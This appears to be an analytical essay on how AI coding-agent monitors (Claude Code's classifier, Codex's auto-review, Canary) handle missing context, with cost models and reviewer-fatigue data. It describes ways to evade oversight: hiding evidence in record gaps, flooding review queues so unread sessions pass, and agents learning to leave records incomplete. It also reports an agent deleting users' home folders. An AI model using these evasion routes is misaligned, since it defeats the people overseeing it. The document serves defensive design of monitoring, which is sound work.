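The safety filter on Anthropic's servers screens incoming requests for harmful content, including the request that sends the conversation to the classifier. Suppose a user who studies malware pastes a sample into the conversation, and later the agent tries to install an ordinary library. The filter may refuse the classifier's request because of the sample, so the classifier never evaluates the installation. Retrying fails because the sample is still in the conversation.

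Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code sent the agent the same rejection message for such a refusal as for a genuine block, and counted the refusal towards the limits at which auto mode pauses. The message would have misled the agent into treating the library installation as dangerous. Claude Code now tells the agent that the denial is not a judgment on the action, and no longer counts the refusal towards those limits.

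The correction seems right, but it removes one way of getting the user involved. When refusals counted, enough of them would pause auto mode and bring back permission prompts. Now the user has to notice the problem and switch modes, which may take a while because Anthropic also leaves these denials out of the usual notifications and the list of recently blocked actions.

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for refusing by default assumed that people would quickly notice a wrongful refusal. That assumption holds for Claude Code only if it shows the refusal somewhere. On 3 November Anthropic added a notice that appears when the check returns no answer about a subagent's action. Before then, the main view showed nothing in such cases.

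Anyone who studies the denials afterwards needs to distinguish actions the reviewer blocked from actions denied without review. If an outage causes 500 unreviewed denials and a developer counts them as blocks, the agent will appear to have misbehaved far more than it did.

### What compaction does to the check

Compaction gets the classifier working again by removing text. Suppose the backup session becomes too long for Claude Code to complete the check. The software registers the failure and holds the deletion. It then compacts the conversation, replacing the early events with a summary. This removes event 31, in which the user mentioned last month's backup. The next request fits, and the classifier returns a well-formed verdict on time. The software detected the first failure, but if this verdict is wrong because event 31 is gone, no error will reveal it and the review will look complete.

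The documentation doesn't fully specify what the classifier reads after compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove a stated limit, which implies that the classifier reads the compacted conversation and doesn't consult the full original. But Anthropic's list of what the classifier reads doesn't mention the summary. The list also covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends, so it doesn't describe what the servers read in server-side review.

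If Claude Code leaves the summary out, the classifier has little beyond the standing instructions and whatever came after the compaction. If it includes the summary, the classifier has more context, but that text was written by a model, like the agent messages that Anthropic withholds from the classifier. The classifier could then mistake a sentence such as "User approved removing old backups" for the user's consent.

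Whether a summary is safer than no summary depends on the default rule for the action. By default, the reviewer blocks the deletion of a backup that the agent didn't create, but a careless summary might lead it to allow the deletion. It allows code pushes to the project's own repository by default, so a summary that preserves the user's objection is better than no summary.

Compaction can also happen when no check has failed. On 30 October Anthropic extended "idle compaction" to two more of its interfaces. If a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, Claude Code summarizes it and may use the summary when the user returns. The summary could omit a limit stated earlier in the conversation, without the classifier reporting a problem.

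Some of Claude Code's safeguards handle gaps in what the classifier can read. One covers commands that delete whatever folder a variable refers to. If the conversation shown to the classifier doesn't include which folder that is, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can clear the block by rerunning the command with the full path written out. This safeguard fails closed when evidence is missing, but the block is very easy to fix, and the fix works equally well if compaction caused the gap.

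Claude Code also checks a project for unsaved changes before running a command that would discard them, and shows the classifier the result. Compaction can't remove this evidence, because Claude Code reads it from the disk at the time of the check.

Neither safeguard can recover something the user wrote. A user who wants a limit to survive compaction could write a deny rule or put the limit in the project's standing instructions, which the classifier reads.

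### How Codex's reviewer handles omitted data

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. It asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second Codex agent, the reviewer, answers these requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is separate because the main agent is trained to complete its task, which puts it under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle.

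The reviewer reads a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. So the reviewer sees more kinds of evidence than Claude Code's classifier does, though it may see only part of each.

The reviewer can also look for missing context itself, using read-only checks. OpenAI's *Add guardian approval MVP* describes the first version, which inherited the main agent's list of approved network addresses for this purpose. In the backup example, such a check could show whether a second copy exists, which would make a mistaken deletion far less serious. It probably couldn't show what the user had written about the backup. OpenAI says the reviewer rarely makes these checks.

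Shortening a transcript can remove the context a reviewer needs. Codex used to replace the entire transcript with a short notice that it had been omitted if the user's messages alone exceeded their length limit. The reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that explained what it was reviewing. In April 2026 OpenAI changed the software to keep a compact but usable transcript in such cases.

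The reviewer's instructions have also told it to treat markers of omitted data as gaps and not to assume that the missing content was benign. They added that missing context "should make you more cautious, not less". This wording comes from a copy of an OpenAI code change that a third party stored in April 2026. OpenAI's documentation now points to different policy files from the one edited in that change, so the current wording may differ.

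The principle is sound, but the reviewer had few ways to act on it. In the April version it returned a risk level, a score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. It could not return "insufficient evidence". To be more cautious, it could only look for more context or report a higher risk, as it would for signs of actual harm. With a rejection, the agent received the standard message that the action posed "unacceptable risk", whether missing context or signs of harm had raised the score.

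The instruction also did not specify how much more cautious to be. In the previous section's worked example, a gap justified a $20 review but was far from enough to justify a flag.

Another instruction in the same version, to generally treat the user's explicit approval as permission to proceed, could conflict with this one. If the omitted event 31 withdrew an earlier approval, the reviewer sees a clear approval and an omission marker, and has to weigh the two instructions against each other.

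When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the rationale and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent often finds an acceptable alternative.

Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. OpenAI doesn't state whether the action can run after a timeout. Presumably it can't, since the approval it required never came.

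A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. Codex records the approval where the reviewer will see it, and the reviewer considers the action again. The reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. For the backup, this would put a lost permission back into the record. It would not help with a lost refusal, because without the refusal the reviewer may well approve the deletion, leaving no denial for the user to correct.

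### Canary's rule for undecided votes

Canary checks outside material, such as a bug report or a change to a software package, before a more capable agent reads it. It doesn't review an agent's record, but like monitors that do, it has to decide what to do when a check is inconclusive.

In the standard setup, three models act as detectors. Each reads the material and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless" under a written policy. They have no tools and write no report. A program called the coordinator checks that the answers are valid and counts them. Two "harmful" votes block the material, and two "harmless" votes let it through. Any other result also blocks it, including when malformed, missing or contradictory answers leave neither side with two votes.

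Under these rules, two "harmless" votes are enough to admit the material even if the third detector crashes. If the other two disagree, or only one gives a valid answer, the material stays out.

GitHub Next tested Canary in June 2026 on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs. The best group of three cheaper models let 4 harmful inputs through and blocked no harmless ones, so blocking undecided cases caused no false alarms with that group. A cheaper group also let 4 harmful inputs through but blocked 3 harmless ones.

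The test used inputs that contained malicious code or hostile instructions, and didn't examine what happens when part of an input is missing. Canary's detectors can't answer "insufficient evidence" either. If software had cut the dangerous line out of a package change before the detectors read it, all three might reasonably vote "harmless", and the coordinator would count a majority for that verdict. Xu found that different models sometimes err in opposite directions when evidence is missing, so a mixed group might disagree about some incomplete inputs, and Canary would then block those inputs.

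### Instructions and enforcement in code

The three systems differ in what sets off their response to a failed or incomplete check, and in who hears about it.

| System | Trigger | Response | Who is asked | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own classifier | The conversation is too long and compaction fails | The action waits for approval or doesn't run | The user, if present | That a denied action went unreviewed |
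| Claude Code with server-side review | The server gives no verdict | Claude Code denies the action | Usually nobody, unless the user leaves auto mode | The cause, if known, and whether a retry could help |
| Codex, omitted data | The transcript contains a marker | The reviewer decides, under an instruction to be more cautious | The user, if the agent stops after a denial | The reviewer's rationale for a denial |
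| Codex, timeout | The reviewer takes too long | Not stated, but presumably the action doesn't run | Not stated | That a timeout isn't proof of danger |
| Canary | Too few detectors agree | The coordinator blocks the material | Whoever the surrounding workflow chooses | Nothing specified; the report goes to the calling software |

Codex's response to omitted data is the only one in the table that depends on a model following an instruction. GitHub Next argues that prompt instructions are not a proper trust boundary, because a model can ignore them, a long context can dilute them and more persuasive text can override them. That argument is about hostile text, but it also applies to an instruction about missing text. In the abstention experiments, instructions worked well when the gap was obvious and poorly when it was small. Codex's reviewer may likewise respond to the loss of half a transcript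 but overlook the loss of one message. Trębacz and colleagues' published evaluations measure approvals and the detection of dangerous actions, but none varies how much of the transcript is missing.

A denial enforced by code doesn't have this weakness. When Claude Code's classifier can't read the conversation, it can't approve the action, however harmless the action looks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, and they don't expect reviewers of this type ever to give deterministic guarantees.

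But code can respond only to failures it can detect, such as a timeout, a malformed answer or a conversation over the limit. Once compaction has removed event 31 and the rest fits within the limit, Claude Code's rule for overlong conversations doesn't apply. Codex's instruction is meant for that situation, and a model that follows it can consider what the user might have written.

Software could handle more of this by applying the fixed list of material gaps suggested earlier. If a user message was missing, the software would hold any deletion until the reviewer received the message or the user answered a question. The reviewer would still have to work out what the message or answer permits, but it could no longer clear the deletion without one of them.

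## What false alarms cost

A rule that holds or escalates records with material gaps will mostly stop harmless work. An escalation isn't a finding of misconduct, so it isn't strictly a false alarm, but it takes a reviewer just as long.

### A day of reviews

Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day and 5% of the records have gaps. Under the assumptions of the earlier single-session example, 5 of those 5,000 sessions are harmful, and the visible text looks benign in half of them. It also looks benign in about 4,945 harmless sessions. The fail-closed design sends all these benign-looking sessions to review, about 4,950 a day, which costs about $99,000 at $20 each. On average, 2.5 of them are harmful, or roughly one in 2,000.

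If reviewers caught every harmful session in time, they would prevent $250,000 in losses a day, so the policy can pay for itself even though almost every review finds nothing. It loses money if reviewers catch fewer than about 40% of the harmful sessions.

Catching 40% may be harder than it sounds. If $20 pays for 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, the reviews take 1,650 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 206 people. Each reviewer does 24 reviews a day and sees a harmful session about once every 82 working days. These figures assume that nobody deliberately triggers escalations to overwhelm the reviewers.

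The policy also doesn't prevent most of the harm that the monitor misses. The other 95,000 sessions have complete records and include 95 harmful ones, and the monitor misses 9.5 of those. Reviewing these sessions too would cost almost $1.9 million a day and prevent at most $950,000 of loss.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Security engineers met this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. If I is that base rate, d the share of intrusion records that set off the alarm, and f the share of innocent records that do, the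 chance that an alarm is real is

P(intrusion given an alarm) = I × d / (I × d + (1 − I) × f)

| Detection rate d | False alarm rate f | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Better detection hardly helps here, because innocent records so heavily outnumber records of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, and he doubted that real systems could get it down to 1 in 100,000 while still detecting most intrusions.

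He also believed that if only a small share of alarms were real, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. At 2%, he wrote, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". He didn't test this, but the reviewers in the example above would face a share of 0.05%, which is 40 times lower.

An intrusion alarm at least responds to something suspicious in the logs, but a fail-closed monitor can raise an alarm just because context is missing, which often isn't evidence of harm. A reviewer who knows this has a fairly good reason to skim.

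*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals instead of acting on every one. An offline monitor could perhaps wait for more evidence in a similar way, but a gate keeps an agent idle while it waits.

### Error rates of the two gates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for the reviewers in their coding agents. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on the 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier, plus 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It measured errors after the fast first pass and again after the slower second pass. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026 and on synthetic dangerous actions.

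| Reviewer | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% of real oversteps, 1.8% of synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code, both passes | 0.4% | 17% of real oversteps, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks |
| Codex auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic oversteps, 0.7% of synthetic hostile instructions |

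Claude Code's second pass prevents many false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. On the 52 real cases, the increase is only about five misses, so its size is uncertain, but misses also increased on the synthetic cases.

Whether the second pass is worth having depends on the base rate of harmful actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, it prevents about 809 wrongful blocks and causes about one extra miss, so it is worth having if a miss does less damage than about 780 wrongful blocks. If 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, that limit falls to about 77 wrongful blocks.

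Codex's 0.9% is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve those requests, and people approve nearly everything. Its 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack: running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed those actions because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The two companies used different test sets, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

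Neither company reports separate error rates for incomplete records, so their figures don't show how missing context affects either reviewer. The 50% miss rate in the worked example is therefore still an assumption.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't give a new false positive rate, but it said that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include at least one denial.

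False alarms alone could account for the Gusto figure, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions under review has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to attack both products with hostile instructions hidden in outside material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the agents, since attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly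 before Anthropic published these results.

### How well people review

When a monitor escalates a case, someone has to read it carefully. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Testing that requires showing them dangerous commands and seeing whether they approve them.

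Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

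The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, so people at work might do better than they did. There is some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions.

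If reviewers of gapped sessions caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the daily policy would cost $99,000 and prevent $34,000 of loss, so the company would do better to clear all 4,950 sessions. That rate is probably too low for reviewers, since someone with 20 minutes and the full record is in a much better position to spot harm than a programmer who wants to get on with a task. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also read them more carefully, because plans are rarer and bear directly on what they want.

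Professional reviewers get tired too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in security operations centers face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of the centers' staff experience burnout. That figure doesn't measure how often analysts miss real threats, though, and the burnout could have other causes, such as night shifts.

### The case for precision

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that for a reviewer of code changes, precision matters more for usability than recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Their reason is that people stop using a defense that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They want each reported finding to score as high as possible on

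P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the loss that a correct finding prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong one does.

The daily calculation above left out the last term. For the gapped session, the first term is about $50 and the review costs $20, so escalating is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than about $30 of further damage. Stopping an overnight run for an unnecessary question could easily cost more than that.

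OpenAI's code reviewer is precise enough to keep people's attention. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It would be much harder to keep people's attention on escalations if only one in 2,000 mattered.

There is also good evidence that many users loosen their permission settings. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let Codex run any command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything. Both companies blame the interruptions, which is plausible, but the figures don't show why users changed their settings.

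Loose settings can lead to the harm that a strict gate is meant to prevent. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when users gave Codex full access, with no sandbox and no auto-review. The model tried to point the variable that stores the home folder's location to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

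In Claude Code's figures, the first pass alone catches 93.4% of real oversteps, while both passes together catch 83%. Using only the first pass would make the gate stricter, but it would also block harmless actions about 21 times as often. If those extra false alarms led more than roughly 11% of users to turn the gate off, the stricter gate would stop less harm overall, assuming those users' agents were as prone to overstep as anyone else's. It seems plausible that more than 11% would turn it off, given how many more false alarms they would see.

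### When the harm is irreversible

The same formula can also justify a great many false alarms. Write S for the loss prevented, V for the cost of checking and F for the damage from a false alarm. An interruption is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above

(V + F) / (S + F)

With V at $20 and F at $30, if losing a backup would cost $100,000, an interruption is justified when the chance of harm is above 0.05%. For a file that somebody could rebuild for $100, the chance must be above 38%. A single precision target for all actions would be wrong for at least one of these, and a gate with a low false alarm rate could still let the backup be lost.

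The argument for precision comes from code review, where a person usually has another chance to catch a bug before it does damage, and can often fix the code afterwards. Nobody has that chance once a backup is deleted or a payment is sent. OpenAI's own gate for actions seems to reflect this difference, since it lists "destructive actions with significant risk of irreversible damage" among the things that auto-review should block.

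Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review two requests a week more carefully than fifty in an afternoon, which would be a reason to send them only the high-stakes ones.

False alarms matter less when nobody has to read them one by one. Trębacz and colleagues let the automatic checks they use in training be over-sensitive, because the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. A developer who uses an offline monitor only to estimate how often agents misbehave could do the same and correct the total by checking a sample.

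### Cheaper ways to handle a gap

A second check by a model can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Claude Code's second pass reviews only the actions that the first pass blocked, so it can add misses but cannot catch those the first pass let through. A stronger model may add fewer misses, since Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user intended. Staged checking also saves computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of a different set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky.

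When a monitor's context is incomplete, a second model helps mainly if it can get the missing text. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a setup. When security software on a computer reports that Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent reads Codex's logs, including the original request, the tool results and the approval decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behavior was expected, an innocent mistake or something worse.

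Some evidence suggests that more context reduces both missed problems and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues compared a code reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could also read the rest of the project and run the code. The reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, though part of the gain may have come from running the code. The improvement in Apollo's test also came mainly from extra context, such as whether a repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

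Escalating only when the session contains an irreversible action would also reduce the load. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend heavy monitoring for high-stakes agents and light monitoring for the rest. Codex's sandbox already sorts actions roughly this way, by whether they could do damage outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.

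The table compares three policies on the daily example, at two levels of human reviewer skill. It assumes that a lookup costs 10 cents and finds the missing text 90% of the time, and that sessions with irreversible actions make up 10% of the harmless gapped sessions and 80% of the harmful ones. It leaves out the cost of rerunning the monitor and following up on anything it then flags.

| Policy for benign-looking records with gaps | Human reviews a day | Cost of reviews and lookups | Remaining loss if reviewers catch everything | Remaining loss if they catch 13.6% |
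|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear them all | 0 | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Review them all | 4,950 | $99,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Review only those with irreversible actions | 497 | $9,900 | $50,000 | $223,000 |
| Fetch the missing text, and review only if the lookup fails | 495 | $10,400 | $45,000 | $67,000 |

Fetching the text does best overall on these assumptions, and by a wide margin if the reviewers are poor, because most of the benefit no longer depends on their attention. But it only works if a log still holds the text. If lookups succeeded only 10% of the time, people would still have to do about 4,450 reviews a day.

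Escalating only irreversible actions works only if software can recognize them. GPT-5.6 deleted the home folder after mistaking it for a temporary one, and a rule that allowed temporary folders to be deleted without escalation might have misclassified it too. In offline review, sorting sessions by reversibility only affects which ones a person reads first.

A gate can also make each false alarm less disruptive by giving the agent a reason for the denial. According to Anthropic's engineering post, a wrongful block then usually leads to one retry. If every wrongful block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would ruin long tasks. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it checked. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

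If the reason mentions the missing user message about last month's backup, the agent might free up space by deleting temporary files it made itself and leave the backup for later. The agent could also point to event 31, which software can then fetch for the classifier.

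## How an adversary could exploit escalation

Any rule for handling gaps gives some people a reason to cause them. If a monitor clears records with gaps, a user who wants something forbidden can avoid being flagged by keeping the evidence out of the record. If it escalates them, someone who wants to delay a colleague's work or keep the reviewers busy can do so by causing gaps in harmless sessions.

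An agent can learn to hide evidence without planning to. If developers train it partly on whether its work passes a monitor, and incomplete records pass more often, training will favor behavior that leaves records incomplete.

In the earlier worked example, the monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions when the record is complete and 50% when it has a gap. The table shows how much of the adversary's advantage from a gap remains under different rules for gapped records that look benign.

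| Rule for benign-looking records with gaps | Share of harmful sessions with gaps that get through |
|---|---|
| The monitor clears them | 50% |
| Reviewers read them and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones | 43% |
| Reviewers read them and catch 80% of the harmful ones | 10% |
| A gate holds the action until someone supplies the missing text | At most 10% |

Escalation therefore removes the incentive to hide evidence only if reviewers catch at least 80% of the harmful sessions they read. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would hardly reduce that incentive. Holding the action works better, but it also gives more power to anyone who can cause gaps in other people's records.

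An adversary can create suspicion as well as delay. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked three models whether 1,100 claims were supported. The models wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims without the source document and 15% with it. Without the document, all three had a balanced accuracy of between 56% and 59%, so the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, had little advantage. If someone removed the user's permission from the backup session, a monitor might well accuse an agent that had done as it was told.

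### When silence is bad news

Two economics papers from 1981 explain when a decision-maker should treat someone's silence as evidence against them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee, but he can say less than he knows. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

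Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, shows the same process with students' grades, spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9. An employer then assumes 2.9 for anyone who stays silent, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better by revealing theirs. The average among the silent falls to 2.45, which leads more students to reveal their grades. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until silence indicates the lowest grade.

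*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman, provided that the buyer can detect whenever he withholds information. In effect, the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know."

Numbering the events in an agent's record comes close to meeting this condition, because a jump in the numbers reveals a missing event. Suppose event 31 is missing, the team that ran the backup session can easily supply it, and software can check it against a stored hash. A gate can then hold the deletion until the team supplies the event. A team that has the user's permission will show it. The original gap might have been an accident, but if the team still doesn't show a message it could easily supply, that is evidence against the team.

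Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, turn this into a rule for automated decisions. Let f(x) be 1 if the system accepts a case with evidence x and 0 if it rejects it. They call the system truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some evidence removed

so that hiding evidence never helps. The earlier test, in which a developer removes material from harmful records and counts the extra misses, also checks for this property.

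The rule can be hard on innocent people. In one example, a college wants to accept applicants who took only the second of two tests and scored high on it, and to reject those who scored low on the first and high on the second. It can't do both, because the second group would leave out their low score and look the same as the first. Given the numbers in the example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups. The model also assumes that applicants can hide only their own scores. A truthful rule protects a company from employees who hide evidence about themselves, but an employee can still be harmed if a colleague removes evidence from their record.

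### Hiding among the innocent

Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that withholding is a problem only when some data are missing for innocent reasons. If none were, the college could reject every applicant who left anything out. The unraveling argument can also fail when data are missing for innocent reasons. It works in Grossman's example because buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, so he has no innocent reason for silence.

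Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that shareholders want. In the version that Smith presents, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove this. Investors can't distinguish this manager from one who is hiding bad news. Since companies whose managers know nothing are average overall, investors don't assume the worst about silence, so managers with bad news benefit from staying silent too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same behavior in a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive.

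Smith's formula gives the cut-off T below which people stay silent. If p is the chance that someone has nothing to show, μ the average, a the lowest possible value and F(t) the share of values below t, then

p(μ − T) = (1 − p) ∫ₐᵀ F(t) dt

A few students who have no grade to show can give cover to many more who hide theirs. In Smith's earlier grades example, if 5% of students have no grade, the cut-off is about 2.37, and 18% of the students who do have a grade hide it. If only 0.1% have no grade, the cut-off falls to 2.06 and about 3% hide theirs.

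Agents' records can have gaps for innocent reasons, such as length limits, crashed logging programs and phone calls. A user who has removed a refusal can therefore blame the software, and the excuse is believable if the software often removes messages.

These models also assume that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from silence, but people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal information to another. Players revealed favorable information and withheld the rest, but many of the other players were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A reviewer who clears sessions with gaps and never learns what was missing gets no such feedback.

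Language models may also fail to detect missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight model setups for checking clinical notes written by AI. The setups scored between 0.792 and 0.944 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered content, but only between 0.500 and 0.634 when the faulty note had something left out, where 0.5 is chance. This is another reason to have software detect missing context and hold the action.

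### What fewer innocent gaps would change

In the worked example, if gaps are equally common in harmful and harmless sessions, about 1 in 2,000 benign-looking sessions with a gap is harmful.

Now suppose the developer repairs the logging and lets the monitor read more of the record, so that the share of harmless sessions with gaps falls from 5% to 0.1%. Harmful sessions still have gaps 5% of the time, because people are causing those gaps on purpose. Gaps are now 50 times as common in harmful sessions, and the earlier formula, with the same base rate and miss rate, gives

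(0.001 × 0.5 × 50) / (0.001 × 0.5 × 50 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.025

or about 1 in 40. The table applies this to the company with 100,000 sessions a day, with reviews that cost $20 and take 20 minutes.

| | 5% of harmless sessions have gaps | 0.1% of harmless sessions have gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 4,950 | 101 |
| Harmful sessions among them | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Daily cost | $99,000 | $2,000 |
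| Full-time reviewers | 206 | 4 |
| How often each reviewer sees a harmful session | Every 82 working days | About every 2 working days |
| Share of harmful sessions that reviewers must catch to cover the cost | 40% | Under 1% |

Preventing innocent gaps makes failing closed far less burdensome and each remaining gap more informative. A gap alone still doesn't justify a flag, since about 39 in 40 of the sessions that still have one are harmless. But reviewers who find a harmful session every other day are more likely to keep reading carefully.

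The 1 in 40 figure holds only if all the gaps in harmful sessions are deliberate. If half were accidental, the repairs would have removed most of those too, and the figure would be about 1 in 80. If all were accidental, it would still be 1 in 2,000. In any of these cases, the company would have only about 100 reviews a day, and most harmful sessions would have complete records, which the monitor judges better.

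People may also stop causing gaps once gaps attract attention. The remaining gaps would then be mostly innocent, and reviewers would rarely find anything. A developer could easily mistake this for a sign that the reviews are pointless and end them, which would bring back the incentive to hide evidence.

### When the review queue is full

Suppose the company now employs five reviewers, who can handle 120 cases a day and usually receive 101. One day somebody causes gaps in 1,000 additional harmless sessions. The reviewers get through 120 of the 1,101 cases, or about 11%.

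If the company approves the unread sessions at the end of the day, it fails open. About 2.2 of the 2.5 harmful sessions expected in the queue get through unread, and someone with a harmful session to hide might cause the flood for this reason. If the company blocks the unread sessions, it stops 981 sessions, nearly all of them harmless, and an adversary who wanted to disrupt its work has succeeded in a single day. The reviewers can handle only 19 more cases a day than normally arrive, so they need about 52 working days to catch up.

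With an offline monitor, unread sessions can simply stay uncleared, but the flood still delays the discovery of real harm.

One defense is to limit how many cases each source of gaps can send to the shared queue. If each project is allowed five a day, a project that caused all 1,000 gaps would send five cases to the shared queue, and the other 995 would wait in a separate one. The reviewers would have 106 cases that day and could finish them. The limit fails if the gaps are spread across 200 projects, because five cases from each would all reach the shared queue. Each case also has to count against the allowance of whoever caused the gap, who may not own the record. If it counts against the owner, a colleague who can cause gaps in that record can use up the owner's allowance and delay all the owner's later cases. When a shared logging service breaks, the resulting cases should count against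 the team that runs it.

The company can also review cases in order of possible harm. If, as assumed earlier, irreversible actions occur in 10% of harmless gapped sessions and 80% of harmful ones, about 12 of the usual 101 cases would go to the front, including 2 of the 2.5 harmful ones. Reviewers could still read every case at the front if a tenth of the flood also contained irreversible actions. But an adversary who knows the order has a reason to make harmless sessions look serious and harmful ones look minor. Reviewers may never reach the cases at the bottom, and the company still has to decide whether to clear or block them.

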